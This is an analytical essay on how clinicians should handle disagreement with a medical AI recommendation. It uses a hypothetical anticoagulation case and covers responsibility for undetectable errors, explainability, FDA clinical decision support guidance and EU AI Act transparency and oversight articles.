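The hospital in the example uses PE-TER, an imaginary system that performs about as well as clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, but Dr. Parker, who is experienced and has spoken to the patient, prefers close monitoring without drugs. The patient is stable and fears bleeding after bad experiences with anticoagulants.

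Dr. Parker and PE-TER agree that there is a clot, so a figure for how accurately the system detects clots does not help. Both recommendations are also cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody disputes the risks either:

| | Serious harm from the clot | Serious bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 1% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 4% | 1% |

A patient who considers the two harms equally bad should choose monitoring, because its total risk is 5%, compared with 7% for the full dose. A patient who considers harm from the clot three times as bad should choose the full dose, because its weighted risk is 9 (3 × 1 + 6), compared with 13 (3 × 4 + 1) for monitoring. Neither a success rate nor an explanation of how PE-TER works can determine which weighting is right. An explanation could at most reveal which weighting the system used, so that Dr. Parker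 could ask whether the patient shares it.

Part of the dispute may be about facts rather than values. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compares the patient with others who are stable and "otherwise healthy", but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If Dr. Parker could see that comparison, she would have a good reason to discount the recommendation before considering values.

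Pozzi and colleagues argue that doctors should not always try to resolve such disagreements. Dr. Parker could reconsider, repeat a test or refer the patient to another specialist. She might also settle on a short course of anticoagulant, which would take PE-TER's advice into account without following it. But a compromise needs its own evidence, because a short course could put the patient at risk of bleeding without protecting them enough against the clot.

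They also argue that a second opinion could cause a dangerous delay or add a third recommendation to the existing two. Delay would be a compelling worry if the patient were collapsing, but this one is stable, and Dr. Parker could phone a colleague within minutes. A colleague who proposed a third treatment could at least explain why.

They conclude that no standard protocol can cover every kind of disagreement. They criticise the overruling approach for being vague, but their own conclusion leaves doctors with some of the same vagueness. Their analysis does suggest a usable first step, which is to find out what the disagreement is about. If the system lacks a relevant fact, the doctor can take that fact into account herself. If the dispute is over which risk is worse, she should ask the patient to choose.

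### Who answers for an error that nobody could see?

The doctor usually signs the decision, whichever approach she takes. Public guidelines often also require a human to bear "ultimate responsibility" for it. Herrmann and colleagues take this to mean that the end user, in medicine the doctor, is responsible for countering any errors the AI makes. They discuss moral praise and blame, not legal liability, and they distinguish making the final decision from being to blame for every aspect of it.

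They ask how a physician can bear this responsibility if she cannot detect the errors. They consider treating AI as a new kind of technology that doesn't fit the model of an individual using a tool, and placing responsibility with manufacturers and healthcare institutions. They also consider requiring explainable systems, but doubt that explanations would let a physician tell a strange error from an unknown correlation.

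Herrmann and colleagues seem to find moving responsibility away from the physician most attractive when she has little time to think. They mention a system in development that recommends a pattern of stitches for repairing a heart valve. The surgeon works by hand, under time pressure, with the heart open, and could make little use of an explanation. They therefore want researchers to develop principles for different types of AI, not a single rule.

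Some philosophers and computer scientists prefer to keep a human decision-maker responsible and to build systems that supply reasons. They point out that so many people contribute to an AI system that it can be impossible to blame any one of them for a particular output. When a system fails, its developers may even have built the best one possible, so that nobody did anything wrong. They argue that a responsible decision-maker has an incentive to be careful and gives the injured person someone to hold to account.

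Their argument rests on a common condition for moral responsibility, that a person must be in a position to know what she is doing. A doctor who orders a full dose of anticoagulant knows that she is doing so. But if the system recommended that dose because of a flaw in the scan, she does not know that she is acting on the flaw. She might notice if the system stated its reasons.

Stated reasons would also help her see where she and PE-TER disagree. PE-TER may have no record of the patient's bleeding, in which case they disagree about the facts. It may have the record but give the bleeding less weight than she does. Or it may disregard the bleeding because surgeons have since repaired the source, which removes a reason against the drug. A counterfactual such as "without the repair, the advice would be monitoring" does not show whether the system counted the repair as a reason for the drug or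 only as removing a reason against it.

The proposal depends on getting the system's real reasons. Its defenders suggest approximating a complex system with a simpler one whose reasons people can follow, much as LIME does, so the same doubts about whether such explanations are faithful apply. A doctor who lacks the system's reasons can still weigh the track records against her own findings and choose the option with the smaller risk, so the defenders overstate their case when they claim she can only resolve a disagreement arbitrarily.

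So it seems fairer to hold her responsible for how she handled the uncertainty than for an error she couldn't detect. A dermatologist who sends the patient home without investigating a 32% chance of melanoma is to blame, even though she couldn't see inside the system. If a hospital installs a new camera without retesting the system and it then misses a melanoma, the hospital is more responsible than the doctor. The manufacturer should be held responsible for claims about accuracy that turn out to be false. Jongsma and Sand also want doctors to learn to watch for declining accuracy and poor input data, so that they can prevent some errors.

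In some cases, nobody will be to blame. That also happens without AI, for example when a competently performed biopsy misses a small tumour. The patient may still deserve compensation, which a health system can pay without finding anyone at fault.

### The United States

US law gives reasons a limited role. A law passed in 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the regulator's current guidance, sets out four conditions that the software has to meet:

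1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It is intended to let her "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

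Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it remains a device under FDA oversight. The skin-cancer system fails the first condition because it analyses photographs. A heat map or written rationale would not exempt it, and the fourth condition does not require its manufacturer to provide either. The law therefore combines elements of the Validation and Explanation Views. It exempts some software from device regulation because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, and it regulates other software as a device whether or not they can.

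The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. It is not binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends describing the software's purpose, inputs and general method in plain language. Clinicians should also be told which patients the data came from and how the software performed in clinical studies, including any groups for which its performance is untested or highly variable. The output should give relevant information about the patient and flag problems such as missing or corrupted data.

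Most of this information concerns the software's reliability. The FDA does not recommend a complete account of how an algorithm reached each output, and its advice applies to complex and proprietary software too.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) also explains that people under time pressure are more likely to rely too much on an automated suggestion, because they cannot properly consider other information. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking and a few test results, provided that only a single output is clinically appropriate. The FDA still oversees the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, and it also oversees software that raises an alarm for sepsis.

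PE-TER would fail the first condition if it analysed the CT scan. If it received the radiologist's written report instead, it would meet that condition but probably fail the third, because it gives one specific treatment where several are reasonable. A ranked list of treatments could meet the third condition. In an emergency, PE-TER would also fail the fourth, because the doctor would probably not have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

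### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification, but the rules for such systems do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026. The law firm COBALT lists medical devices among the products whose high-risk obligations now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports that obligations for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act start on 2 December 2027.

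The rules for medical devices could change again before then. A December 2025 European Commission proposal would make the existing device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation of every output.

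Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (quoted in Pozzi and colleagues).

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the AI system must be on the Annex III list. That list includes systems for emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so the patient with the spot on the heel would normally have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the skin-cancer system's role.

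### What would satisfy these rules?

The table gives a plausible reading of the US condition on independent review and of Articles 13 and 14. The US column applies only to software that meets the other three conditions.

| What the clinician receives | US independent review | EU Articles 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | Useful, but not enough | Required, but not enough |
| Figures for patient groups | Recommended, but not enough | Required where appropriate, but not enough |
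| Confidence score or monitor's flag | Can reveal doubt, but not the basis of the advice | Can support oversight, but not enough |
| Heat map or feature score | Feature scores may help if faithful; image software is not eligible | May help if she can interpret it correctly |
| Findings and sources she can check | Closest fit, if they are the actual basis | Helpful, but not always required |

The condition in the last row matters because a rationale can be true without being faithful to how the AI reached its recommendation. A clinician who checked such a rationale would not have done what the US law requires, which is to review the basis of the recommendation.

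Article 86 entitles the patient to learn how the AI contributed to the decision and what else decided it. This is different from anything in the table, and a success rate or heat map would not be enough. A hospital could often give this explanation without knowing how the system works internally. For example, it could tell a patient that the triage software suggested a low priority, and that a nurse accepted the suggestion because the patient's pulse and blood pressure were normal.

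Of the three approaches to disagreement, only compulsory deference clearly conflicts with these rules. A hospital that forbade its doctors to override a high-risk system's output would take away a power that Article 14 is meant to secure. A doctor may still choose to follow the system. Neither the US condition nor the EU articles require her to consult a second clinician, but a hospital could adopt the rule of disagreement as its own policy.
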